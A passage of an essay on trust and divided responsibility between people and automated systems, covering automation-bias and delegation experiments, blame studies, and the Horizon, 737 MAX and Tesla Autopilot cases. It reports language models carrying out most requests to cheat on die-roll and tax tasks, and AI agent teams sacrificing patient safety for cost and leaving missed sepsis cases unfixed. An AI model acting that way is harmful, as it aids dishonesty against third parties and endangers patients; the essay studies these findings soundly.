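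Another remedy is to make people think before they accept an answer. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and her colleagues tested designs that do this, including one that required people to make an initial decision before they saw the advice. People accepted wrong advice less often with these designs than with ordinary explanations. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) compared different questions about an AI system's plan for a writing task. People who had to examine the plan's assumptions overlooked errors least often, and people who had to consider "what if" questions overlooked them most often, but neither group differed clearly from people who got no questions.

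A more radical remedy is to hide the system's advice from the person, who then can't defer to it. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) has the person and the system judge each case separately and then combines their judgements, which improved accuracy. But somebody would have to be responsible for the rule that decides what happens when the two disagree.

### What this means for the four views

These results weaken the idea that an operator's own trust can be the basis for much responsibility. The radiologist may be right to trust the system in general, because it has a good record, but she can't be expected to sense which label is wrong. If the hospital wants her to answer for her trust, it has to tell her regularly what she and the system have missed, because otherwise she trusts the system mostly for lack of news about its errors and her own.

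*Augmentation or erosion?* cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether they believed it came from an AI system or a human expert. This result also gives little support to the view that only humans can be trusted. Calling the system a tool and reserving trust for colleagues would probably not have made the radiologist look more carefully.

The view that responsibility should follow control gets more support. About six in seven testers allowed the dangerous command, although they had full authority to refuse it. Formal authority to overrule a system is therefore poor evidence of control. Whoever decides how many approvals a person must give in a day has some responsibility for the ones given without thought.

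Those who would replace trust with checks also need to check the people doing the checking. If radiologists caught as few errors as the testers did, the hospital could easily count them as a safeguard while getting very little protection from them. Laux seems right to demand that institutions test their human overseers beforehand, but a test in the first week would miss a later decline.

### A study outside the laboratory

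Most of these experiments last a few hours and contain far more errors than normal work. To find out whether calibration can last, researchers would have to follow people for a year or more at realistic error rates, and measure what they do as well as what they say. *Tailored to you* (2026), which studies the effects of personalised language models over time, includes a useful behavioural test of over-reliance. Participants try to list plausible uses for an object and can copy from 20 AI suggestions, ten of which are impossible. The test counts how many impossible suggestions they copy.

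A hospital version could follow 400 radiologists and use the method already suggested for testing oversight, showing them old scans that have confirmed tumours but are falsely labelled "clear". Half of the radiologists, chosen at random, would get a monthly report of what they and the system had missed. If each radiologist received one mislabelled scan about every ten weeks, each group of 200 would see about 400 in 20 weeks, roughly the number such a test needs. After six months, the researchers would add more false labels to scans from one type of scanner only.

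If the radiologists with reports became more careful about that scanner, kept accepting correct labels on the others, and were still doing both at the end of the year, calibrated trust would be realistic to ask of people at work. If they became less careful over time despite the reports, hospitals would have to stop counting the second look as a safeguard and find the errors some other way.

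## Whether sharing a task with a machine weakens responsibility

Even people who trust a machine exactly as much as it deserves might care less about the result because it does part of the work. Kropp and Renner warned that everyone involved may leave responsibility to someone else. Some critics go further and say that nobody takes responsibility when it is shared with a machine.

Researchers have measured how responsible people feel when they share a task with a machine, how they behave, and whom onlookers blame when something goes wrong. These results can differ. For example, a radiologist may feel less responsible for her reports but still read every scan carefully, and a jury may blame her regardless of how responsible she felt.

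### How responsible people feel

The sense of agency is the feeling of controlling one's actions and their effects. Psychologists can measure it directly by asking people, or indirectly through intentional binding, the tendency to perceive a deliberate action and its effect as closer together in time than they were.

Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, used this effect to study autopilots. *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* reports that participants in a simulator had to change an aircraft's course whenever an alarm warned of a conflict. They chose a heading, set it with a scroll wheel and pressed a button to carry it out. Then they estimated how long the simulator took to report success. The researchers tested four levels of automation, and the estimates grew longer as the level increased. This suggests that people felt less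 like the cause of what happened. The estimates were also related to participants' own reports of control.

Later results are less consistent. In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), military cadets played drone operators who had to decide whether to attack when civilians might be at risk. They said they felt less responsible when they worked with either of two AI systems. But intentional binding, an indirect measure of the sense of agency based on timing, became stronger in the morally difficult situations, so it did not simply confirm what the cadets said. *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency* found that binding tracked the sense of agency when two people acted together, but not when a person acted with a computer. The measure is therefore weakest for teamwork between people and machines.

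People's own accounts are probably better evidence, although people may give them partly to excuse themselves. These accounts may also reflect people's opinion of the machine more than their real contribution, as Douer and Meyer found.

Feelings may not predict conduct very well either. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* describes a study of self-driving cars in which respondents generally accepted responsibility for operating the car, but their sense of agency did not significantly affect whether they intended to take back control in an emergency. The study measured intentions, and drivers might act differently in a real emergency. Still, a hospital that wants to know whether its radiologists take responsibility should look at what they do.

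### What people do when a machine can do it for them

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) studied what people do when a machine can cheat for them. In the first experiment, 597 people saw ten die rolls and were paid according to the numbers reported, from one cent for a one to six cents for a six, so they could earn more by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves, and the others had to instruct a simple program to do it. The researchers repeated the experiment with 801 people who could choose whether to delegate, and got very similar results.

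| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| They reported each roll themselves | About 95% |
| They told the program what to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| They chose example data for the program to learn from | About 50% |
| They set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

People cheated most when they could get the program to lie without spelling out the lie. The dial they used for this exaggerates the result somewhat, because only one of its seven settings counted as honest and a random choice would usually have counted as cheating. But honesty also fell among people who instead had to write a rule for each of the six possible rolls. A careless mistake in one rule could count as cheating, which may explain part of this drop. Even so, the drop among rule writers is the best evidence in the study that delegation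 itself makes dishonesty easier, and Köbis and colleagues had not expected it.

A manager could use scan-reading software in the same way. He might never tell a radiologist to ignore faint shadows, but he could choose a setting called "efficient" that made the software flag fewer of them.

In further experiments, people wrote instructions in ordinary language, some for a human assistant and some for a large language model. When the task was to report die rolls, they did not ask the models to cheat more than they asked humans to, and when it was to declare income for tax, they asked only slightly more. Human assistants carried out only about 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating, even though refusing cost them money, whereas the models carried out about 60% in the tax task and 95% in the die task.

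Replacing a person with a machine weakens a safeguard, because a human assistant who receives a dishonest instruction may refuse and so protect others from the person giving it. The four models in the study are now old, and current ones may refuse more often. An explicit ban at the end of the user's instructions worked best, but whoever writes it has to foresee the particular kind of cheating.

People sometimes behave worse when they delegate to a machine, but not always. In *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI*, people who involved an AI system in dividing money gave less to the other person, even though generous people were more likely to involve it. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* found that delegation made people more cooperative in a game in which a group has to contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. A review by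 Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, concludes that the effect depends on the conditions. Giving instructions in advance can commit people to a generous plan or let them hide a selfish one.

### AI agents that leave safety to each other

Responsibility can also get lost without anyone feeling less guilty. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with teams of agents running on the same model. Each team had eight programmers and a project manager that split the work into eight parts. The study looked for diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists have seen in experiments where people are less likely to help a stranger when others are present.

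One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. It had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, because treating the 27 patients needed to reach 95% would already bring the average to $1,445. The agents therefore had to choose between patient safety and cost. A second task was to recommend popular news articles while avoiding misinformation, which often attracted the most readers.

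The teams usually chose less safety than a single agent did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. But the same model had the smallest gap on the news task, at 3 points. A hospital therefore couldn't predict how a team would behave by testing one agent, or even by testing the team on another task.

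The researchers then changed how the teams worked. One arrangement added a safety lead, a programmer whose job was to make the whole system safe and who was allowed to edit any part of it. Another added a safety document, which the manager wrote before dividing the work and which set out what the finished system had to achieve. The table shows how much each arrangement improved on an ordinary team, averaged over the models.

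| Arrangement | Sepsis cases caught | Recommended articles free of misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | +24 points | +12 points |
| Team with safety lead and document | +32 points | +9 points |
| Team with safety lead | +26 points | +2 points |
| Team with safety document | +15 points | +5 points |
| Team with group chat | +13 points | +4 points |

The lead and the document together were the most reliable remedy. The lead alone worked well on sepsis but made almost no difference on news. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the researchers told the reviewers to look for safety problems.

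Telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system did not reliably help either. Those programmers also had instructions to fix any safety problem they saw, in any part of the program. This result is especially relevant to shared responsibility because all the programmers had this duty, but it was not assigned to any one of them in particular.

On the sepsis task, much of the gap came from agents that never tested the finished program, or that noticed missed cases and didn't try to fix them. When Srinivasan and colleagues controlled for whether agents tested the program, noticed missed cases and attempted repairs, the single agent's advantage shrank from 24 points to 4. On the news task it shrank only from 12 to 10, so something else must explain most of that gap. The researchers assigned the arrangements at random but only observed the testing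 and repairs, so the explanation is less certain than the effect of the remedies.

A good agent should also often stay within its assigned task, because an agent that rewrote other agents' work whenever it saw fit could itself cause harm. For the same reason, the hospital's technician should report that the scan reader needs a new test rather than retrain it himself.

### Whom onlookers blame

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) points out that legal decisions about what caused a harm often rest on common sense. Ordinary people's judgements can therefore affect who pays.

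Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked people about imaginary crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second driver who was supposed to correct mistakes, and either could be a human or a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, people put most of the blame on that driver, whether human or machine.

When the human and the machine both made mistakes, people blamed the human more. On a scale from 0 to 100, the difference was about 17 points in the first two studies and 11 when the stories looked like newspaper articles. When the researchers showed such articles to a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans, participants still blamed the human more, but by only 2.6 points.

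People also blamed the machine and its maker less for a fatal mistake when a human was supposed to be watching, giving them 60 points rather than the 76 they gave for a fully automated car. Awad and Levine worry that juries will therefore put too little pressure on manufacturers. The later experiment on partly automated cars supports this worry, because people blamed drivers for crashes they could hardly have avoided.

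A Swiss survey produced different results for cases where the human has no control. In December 2018, 799 students judged four invented criminal cases and ticked everyone they thought responsible. In one, a train derailed and killed five people. In another, a hospital misjudged how urgently a pregnant woman needed care, and she died. Each case had four versions, in which a person acted alone, a machine assisted, a machine took over, or a machine that could learn took over.

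Respondents spread responsibility more widely when a machine assisted the user, but they did not relieve the user of it. When a person acted alone, 72% named only one responsible party, compared with 45% when a machine assisted. About 80% still held the user responsible when the machine assisted, but only 27% did when it took over. Many then chose the software company (48%) or the organisation that introduced the system. At most 7% chose the machine.

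The share of respondents who answered "nobody" rose only from 6% when a machine assisted to 12% when a learning machine took over, which suggests that most did not share the critics' view. The respondents were mostly young students, and they said who was responsible but not how much. The train case also partly suggested an answer, since in the version with a machine in control someone had programmed the autopilot wrongly. A more worrying result is that about a quarter still blamed a user with no direct control, so the person onlookers blame is not always someone who could have prevented the harm.

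The wording used to describe a machine can also change whom people hold responsible. *Exploring human-autonomous interactions* (Lo Bue, Prével and Salatino, 2026) summarises an experiment by Petersen and Almor that compared phrases such as "Dr. AI advised" and "The AI system was used to advise". The choice of phrase changed people's judgments of responsibility, especially among those with little experience of such systems. This gives some experimental support to Ryan's worry that language can divert responsibility from companies, although the experiment did not test the word "trustworthy".

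### The radiologist in front of a jury

In a case much like the missed tumour, mock jurors read about a radiologist who overlooked a brain bleed. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), half sided with the patient when an AI system had also missed the bleed. Only a third did so when they also learned how often the system's negative results were wrong.

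The share of a system's "clear" labels that are wrong can make a miss look more excusable than it is. Suppose a system reads 8,000 scans, 40 of which show a tumour, and misses four. It has missed one tumour in ten, but only about one in 2,000 of its "clear" labels is wrong, because nearly all the patients are healthy. A jury that hears the second figure should also hear the first.

Jurors were harsher when the AI had found the bleed and the radiologist overruled it. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports a follow-up in which 282 participants read about such a case. Nearly 75% thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care if the radiologist read the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it. This fell to 53% if the radiologist had also read the scan beforehand, without the AI's result. The radiologist was wrong in both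 versions, but seems to have received some credit for the independent reading.

The participants were lay people reading short descriptions, not juries that had heard witnesses and deliberated. But if real juries react the same way, a radiologist is safer from blame when she agrees with the machine. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, warns that this caution causes patients anxiety and leads to unnecessary tests. Sharing work with a machine can therefore weaken responsibility when people fear blame as well as when they don't, because a radiologist who signs off on whatever the system finds is protecting herself instead of the patient.

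### Is the problem sharing, or unnamed duties?

The findings on blame give the critics little support, and those on feelings are too mixed to settle much. The evidence on behaviour is more serious, but it conflicts.

The die-roll experiments suggest that sharing a task with a machine can itself weaken responsibility. People who had to write an explicit rule for every roll knew the program was following their instructions, yet they cheated more than people who reported the rolls themselves. Clear duties might not have stopped them, though they might have cheated less if they had expected to explain the rules to someone.

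The results from the AI teams suggest that sharing a task without assigning specific duties is the bigger problem. Telling everyone to be responsible worked poorly, whereas a lead with real authority and a written statement of the goal restored most of the lost safety. This resembles Thompson's proposal to appoint particular people to look for structural defects. At the hospital, one person would answer for the combined performance of scanners, software and radiologists, and a published document would state how many tumours they may miss together. That person would also need the power to switch the system off, because otherwise she would only be the next to take the blame.

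Making a named person responsible for safety may affect people differently from AI agents. It could work better with people because the named person has a reputation to lose, or worse if everyone else stops looking for problems because they see safety as that person's job.

An experiment could test this by giving people a problem to notice that the machine's labels don't cover. Volunteers with some training would read scans alone, with a human colleague or with a machine. All would read the same warning that images from unapproved scanners are dangerous. Half would hear only that the results must be safe, while the other half would hear that they personally had to report such images and explain any they let through. Partway through, a small note on the screen would show that the next scans came from an unapproved scanner. Reporting the scans would take five unpaid minutes.

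If sharing itself weakens responsibility, people with a partner should report the scanner less often than people working alone, even when the duty is assigned to them by name. If the problem is that the general instruction doesn't assign the duty to anyone by name, only people given that instruction should show this gap. Suppose that, with the general instruction, 60% of people report the scanner when they work alone and 45% when they work with a machine. To have a good chance of detecting whether assigning the duty by name closes the gap, the researchers would need about 340 people in each of the six groups, or roughly 2,000 in total.

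Researchers could also ask the participants how responsible they felt, and show mock jurors accounts of the unreported scans. The study would then measure feelings, behaviour and blame for the same events. If a named duty closed the gap for people with a human colleague but not for people with a machine, the critics would be right that machines are a special case.

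## Three failures of trust and how blame was divided

Courts and official inquiries have had to divide the blame for failures of trust, usually after years of argument over who knew what. In Britain, the Post Office believed its accounting software rather than the people who ran its branches, and courts convicted hundreds of innocent people. Boeing relied on pilots to correct the failures of an automated function it had not told them about. In Florida, a jury had to divide fault for a fatal crash between an inattentive driver and Tesla.

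### Shortfalls that did not exist

In 1999, the Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by the Japanese company Fujitsu through its British subsidiary ICL. Self-employed subpostmasters ran most of the branches and regularly checked their cash and stock against Horizon's figures. Their contracts made them liable for losses caused by carelessness or error, but in practice the Post Office demanded that they make up any shortfall. Some paid from their savings. Others confirmed figures they knew were wrong so that they could open the next morning, and the Post Office then prosecuted them for false accounting or theft.

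Faults in Horizon had created many of these shortfalls, but a subpostmaster had little chance of discovering this. She could see her own transactions but not Fujitsu's records of known errors, and she didn't know that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely. Helpline staff told many callers that nobody else was having the same problem. The Post Office was much better placed to find out, because it received complaints from all over the country and could ask Fujitsu about them.

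Seema Misra ran a Post Office branch in West Byfleet, Surrey, and stood trial in 2010 for stealing about £74,000. She blamed Horizon, but her expert had only part of the data he needed. A Fujitsu engineer, Gareth Jenkins, gave expert evidence for the prosecution. The jury convicted her, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant. In 2013, a barrister advising the Post Office concluded that Jenkins had not told the courts about faults he knew of. The Court of Appeal quashed Misra's conviction in 2021.

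### The presumption that a computer works

English law made it harder for defendants like Misra to challenge the software. As Computer Weekly explains, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 had required proof that a computer was operating properly before a court could use its output. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, found this requirement impractical, and Parliament repealed it with effect from 2000. Courts were left with the common-law presumption, summarised in the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), that a computer was operating correctly unless there was evidence to the contrary.

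The presumption resembles the principle of reliance in German criminal law, since both allow trust until there are signs of trouble. But a surgeon who relies on a colleague can usually see those signs, while a defendant may have no access to the machine. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a group of academics who study AI in criminal justice, argued that subpostmasters could not realistically rebut the presumption and that the burden should shift.

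Even a very reliable system's records can be weak evidence against a particular person. Suppose 12,000 branches balance their accounts once a week, which makes 624,000 balances a year. The software creates a false shortfall in one balance in 10,000, so it is right 99.99% of the time. If theft causes a shortfall in only one balance in 20,000, there will be about 62 false shortfalls a year and 31 real ones. Two thirds of the people accused because of these shortfalls would be innocent, even though a witness could truthfully tell the jury that the system hardly ever goes wrong.

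The government has partly defended the presumption. According to DIGIT, it said that the wrongful convictions came from deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and that changing the presumption would not stop a party from misleading a court. Misra's case partly supports this, because her lawyers did challenge Horizon and mainly lacked documents. But if the Post Office had been required to prove that Horizon worked, its lawyers would have needed to ask Fujitsu about known faults before each trial. Someone determined to hide the faults might still have done so, but everyone else would have been more likely to learn about them.

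### Who has answered for Horizon

In 2019, after 555 claimants sued the Post Office, the High Court found that the early version of Horizon was not remotely robust and that bugs had caused false shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021. It held that the Post Office had failed to investigate and disclose problems with Horizon, and had in effect reversed the burden of proof by treating shortfalls reported by an unreliable system as real losses. In 2024, Parliament took the unusual step of quashing most of the remaining convictions by statute.

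The first volume of the public inquiry's final report appeared in July 2025. According to The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*, around 1,000 people were wrongly convicted between 1999 and 2015, and the inquiry's chair, Sir Wyn Williams, saw a "real possibility" that 13 people had killed themselves because of what happened to them. Neighbourhood Retailer's *Official inquiry finds Post Office scandal had “disastrous impact on victims”* reports that he was satisfied that senior and some less senior Post Office employees "knew or at the least should have known" that the system could make errors.

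That volume covers the harm to victims and their compensation. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025) lists other subjects of the inquiry, including how the Post Office prosecuted people, what executives at the Post Office and Fujitsu knew and when, and how well the government, as owner, supervised the Post Office. Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* said that the full report could not appear before September 2026 and probably would not appear even then, and that the police were waiting for it before recommending any charges.

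The organisation has therefore accepted responsibility much sooner than any individual has had to. In a Post Office (2025) statement, its chair, Nigel Railton, admitted that it "did not listen to postmasters". The compensation schemes had paid over £1.2 billion to 9,100 people, according to the Post Office's *We apologise unreservedly*. Much of this is public money, and Fujitsu acknowledged in 2024 that it had a moral obligation to contribute. This is the problem of many hands, but it differs from Thompson's version because the difficulty has been more that it has taken decades to establish who was at fault than that no individual was.

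### Where reform stands in late 2026

The presumption still applies. The ministry's call for evidence closed in April 2025. Almost a year later, Lord Beamish, who has campaigned for the subpostmasters, told the House of Lords that he thought the subject had gone into the "too hard to deal with" category (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). He also said that the Post Office was opposing the first appeal over Capture, an earlier accounting program that ran from floppy disks.

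In February 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed bringing back section 69. By March she had a milder version, which would have abolished the presumption but let courts use computer evidence if nobody challenged it, nobody could reasonably challenge it, or the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. She withdrew this amendment on 10 March after discussions with the minister. Lord Arbuthnot, another campaigner, understood that the minister preferred to change the rules of criminal procedure. He said she had written to him that France requires digital evidence to be shown to be reliable and unaltered, and that systems in Germany must meet formal test protocols. Parallel Parliament quotes him as saying that those countries' criminal processes "have not ground to a halt".

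The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee was more worried about delay. Its *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) mention "potentially severe consequences" if every case required proof that a computer was working correctly. This is a fair worry, since a trial may involve hundreds of text messages and camera timestamps that nobody disputes. But Chakrabarti's March version would have largely avoided the problem, because unchallenged evidence would have needed no such proof.

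The committee approved draft rule changes for ministers to discuss with the peers who had spoken in the debate. Its *1 May 2026 agenda* describes them as encouraging compliance with existing conditions for using such evidence. One condition, in section 129 of the Criminal Justice Act 2003, is that when a machine's statement depends on information from a person, someone must prove that the information was accurate. This guards against wrong input, but Horizon could produce a wrong balance even when the input was correct. *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, most of which took effect on 5 October, did not change the part on hearsay, where the committee had planned to put the new provisions.

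### The function Boeing left out of the manual

Boeing's 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and they sit higher and further forward. When the nose is already high, the engine housings produce extra lift that tends to push it higher still. Boeing wanted the plane to handle like its predecessors so that airlines would not have to retrain pilots in simulators. It therefore added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS.

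A sensor on each side of the nose measures the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. MCAS worked like this:

1. It took its reading from only one of the two sensors.
2. If the angle was too high while a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up, it tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees in about nine seconds.
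3. The pilots could interrupt it with switches on the control column. But if the sensor still showed a high angle, MCAS started again five seconds after they let go.

A faulty sensor could therefore make MCAS push the nose down repeatedly. In an earlier design, MCAS could move the stabiliser by only 0.6 degrees and needed a second kind of signal before it acted. When Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, it removed that requirement and let MCAS move the stabiliser further.

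Boeing assumed that pilots would treat a false activation of MCAS like any other runaway stabiliser, for which they already had a procedure, and would react within about four seconds. In 2016 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The assumption was already doubtful. A House of Representatives committee later reported that in 2012 one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had called the result catastrophic. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US accidents, found that Boeing had tested how pilots responded to a false activation without also simulating the sensor failure that could cause it. The test pilots therefore didn't have to cope with the other alarms that such a failure sets off.

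### Two crashes

Before the first crash, mechanics at the Indonesian airline Lion Air fitted a second-hand sensor that was wrong by about 21 degrees. On the plane's next flight, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. With help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, the crew used the cutout switches to cut power to the stabiliser and landed safely. But their report left out important details, including their use of the switches.

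The next morning, 29 October 2018, a new crew took off from Jakarta on Flight 610. The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times before handing control to the first officer, whose corrections were too brief. The plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

Boeing then reminded pilots of the cutout procedure, and a few days later it told airlines about MCAS by name. An FAA analysis in December estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA still let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

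On 10 March 2019, a sensor on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 failed just after take-off from Addis Ababa. This crew had more information than the Lion Air crew, and they did cut the power to the stabiliser. But the engines were still at take-off thrust, and the plane was flying too fast for the pilots to turn the hand wheel that moves the stabiliser. They restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died.

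### How investigators divided the causes

Together, the investigations found causes at every level. Indonesia's final report on Flight 610 listed nine contributing factors, while American investigators and the House committee looked more closely at Boeing and the FAA.

| Party | Main failings |
|---|---|
| Boeing | Relied on one sensor, overestimated how well pilots would respond, and left MCAS out of the manual |
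| FAA | Delegated much of the safety assessment to Boeing's employees and did not fully understand the final version of MCAS |
| Lion Air and its repair contractor | The contractor miscalibrated the sensor, the airline could not show that its mechanics had tested it properly, and the logbook was incomplete |
| Lion Air crew | Had difficulty with the checklist, with communication and with flying by hand amid several alarms |

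An Indonesian investigator said the crash might not have happened if any one of the nine factors had been absent. That makes each factor a cause in the sense Porter and colleagues use, but it doesn't mean each party deserves equal blame. The Lion Air pilots had never heard of the function and had only seconds to make sense of it, even though Boeing had had years to describe it.

The investigators of the second crash disagreed more. Ethiopia's final report, published in 2022, attributed the crash to MCAS. The NTSB agreed that MCAS was central, but objected that the report included too little about how the crew handled the plane's speed and the emergency. Both sides had some stake in the outcome, because Ethiopia owns the airline and Boeing is American. The two explanations are compatible, since the pilots could have reduced thrust and Boeing could have foreseen that pilots facing many alarms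 might forget to.

The pilots could easily have become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, and some early commentators said that better-trained crews would have coped. But the official investigations put much of the responsibility on Boeing and the FAA. In 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. It agreed to pay over $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge, with most of the money going to its airline customers and $500 million to the victims' families. It also accepted liability to the families of those who died in Ethiopia. A jury acquitted the only employee prosecutors charged, and in November 2025 a judge dismissed the revived case against Boeing after the company made a new agreement with the government.

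Boeing's redesigned MCAS compares both sensors, acts only once for each high reading and never pushes the nose down harder than the pilots can counter by pulling back. Pilots also get simulator training, which Boeing had tried to avoid. These changes suggest that Boeing could do much more than the pilots to make the system safe.

### A dropped phone in Florida

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo with Autopilot on. Autopilot could steer and keep its distance from other cars, but it required the driver to watch the road. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 (ifeng Tech, 2026) reports that the car ran a stop sign and a red light at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

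McGee settled with the victims separately. Benavides's family and Angulo also sued Tesla, and in August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found that Autopilot's design was defective and that Tesla had not adequately warned drivers. The jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It set compensatory damages at $129 million, of which Tesla owed about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million.

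The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had encouraged more trust than Autopilot deserved. They pointed to the system's name and to optimistic public statements by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive. Tesla also let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for, and didn't do enough to make sure they were paying attention. McGee testified that he had expected the system to help him if he made a mistake.

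Tesla replied that McGee had trusted Autopilot in a way the company had told him not to. In the manual and on the display, Tesla instructed drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and stay alert. McGee also had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's speed control and kept it from braking. Tesla said that no car available in 2019 would have prevented the crash, and that McGee had accepted responsibility from the start.

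Both arguments have some force. A driver who looks for his phone while pressing the accelerator is careless, and McGee didn't need to understand Autopilot to know that. But his mistake was also foreseeable. When the regulator NHTSA closed a long investigation of Autopilot in 2024, it concluded that drivers expected more of the system than it could do, and that this had led to foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes. This finding is stronger evidence for the plaintiffs' general argument than McGee's testimony, since he had an interest in sharing the blame. But it doesn't show that a better warning would have made him look up.

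The plaintiffs also had trouble getting the evidence. Tesla said it could not find important data from the crash, but an expert working for the plaintiffs recovered it. Tesla called its failure to find the data an honest mistake. Without that data, the jury would have known much less about what the car had detected before the impact.

The percentages are a judgement, and the jurors did not have to explain why they chose 33% rather than 20% or 50%. Two California juries had cleared Tesla in other Autopilot cases in 2023. The Swiss court that convicted the driver in the 2016 Tesla crash did not have to choose a percentage, because it was judging only his criminal negligence.

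### The appeal

In early 2026, the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict, and Tesla appealed. On 9 July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeal court to throw out the judgment, or at least reduce the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. According to 凤凰网科技, they argued that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation and that the trial court had failed to apply Florida's legal limit.

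The effect of such a limit depends on which figure is tripled. Three times Tesla's $43 million is about $128 million, which would reduce its total to roughly $170 million. Three times the full $129 million is $387 million, well above what the jury awarded. Reducing the punitive damages would not change the division of fault. A Florida senator also proposed a law to limit the liability of companies that make such driver-assistance systems, but it stalled in committee in March.

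### Which view explains which outcome

The Post Office trusted its operators, the subpostmasters, too little. When they and the software disagreed, it treated only the subpostmasters as possibly wrong. The view that checks and enforceable duties should replace trust explains this case best. The law had removed a check on computer evidence, and the truth came out when claimants and courts forced the Post Office to produce documents. But the Post Office already had a duty to disclose evidence that helped defendants, and it broke that duty for years. The duty did little to protect Misra while the Post Office also investigated her, prosecuted her and controlled access to the records.

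Those who say only people can be trusted could add that the courts were really trusting people at the Post Office and Fujitsu to report the computer's faults, not trusting the computer itself. The presumption made this easy to overlook because it was about whether the computer worked, not whether those people were telling the truth.

Boeing made nearly the opposite mistake and relied heavily on its operators without informing them. The view that responsibility should follow control fits the investigators' findings well. The Lion Air pilots had the authority to switch off the stabiliser's power, but they didn't know enough for that authority to give them real control. Boeing had that knowledge and could change the design. The Ethiopian pilots knew more, which is a reason to examine their conduct more critically, but they had never practised for this failure in a simulator. The case is also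 a warning to anyone who defends trust as a basis for dividing work, because Boeing trusted pilots to do their part without telling them what it was.

In the Florida case, McGee could have prevented the crash by looking at the road, so it makes sense that he received two thirds of the fault. If momentary control were all that mattered, though, he should probably have received nearly all of it. Tesla's third is easier to explain by the idea that a company that invites drivers to trust its system takes on some responsibility for how far they depend on it, even if the manual tells them not to. Of the three cases, this one gives the best support to the proposal that trust can be a basis for shared responsibility, but that support rests on one jury's verdict. If the appeal court decided that McGee's foot on the accelerator made Tesla's design and warnings irrelevant, the case would support the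 control view instead.
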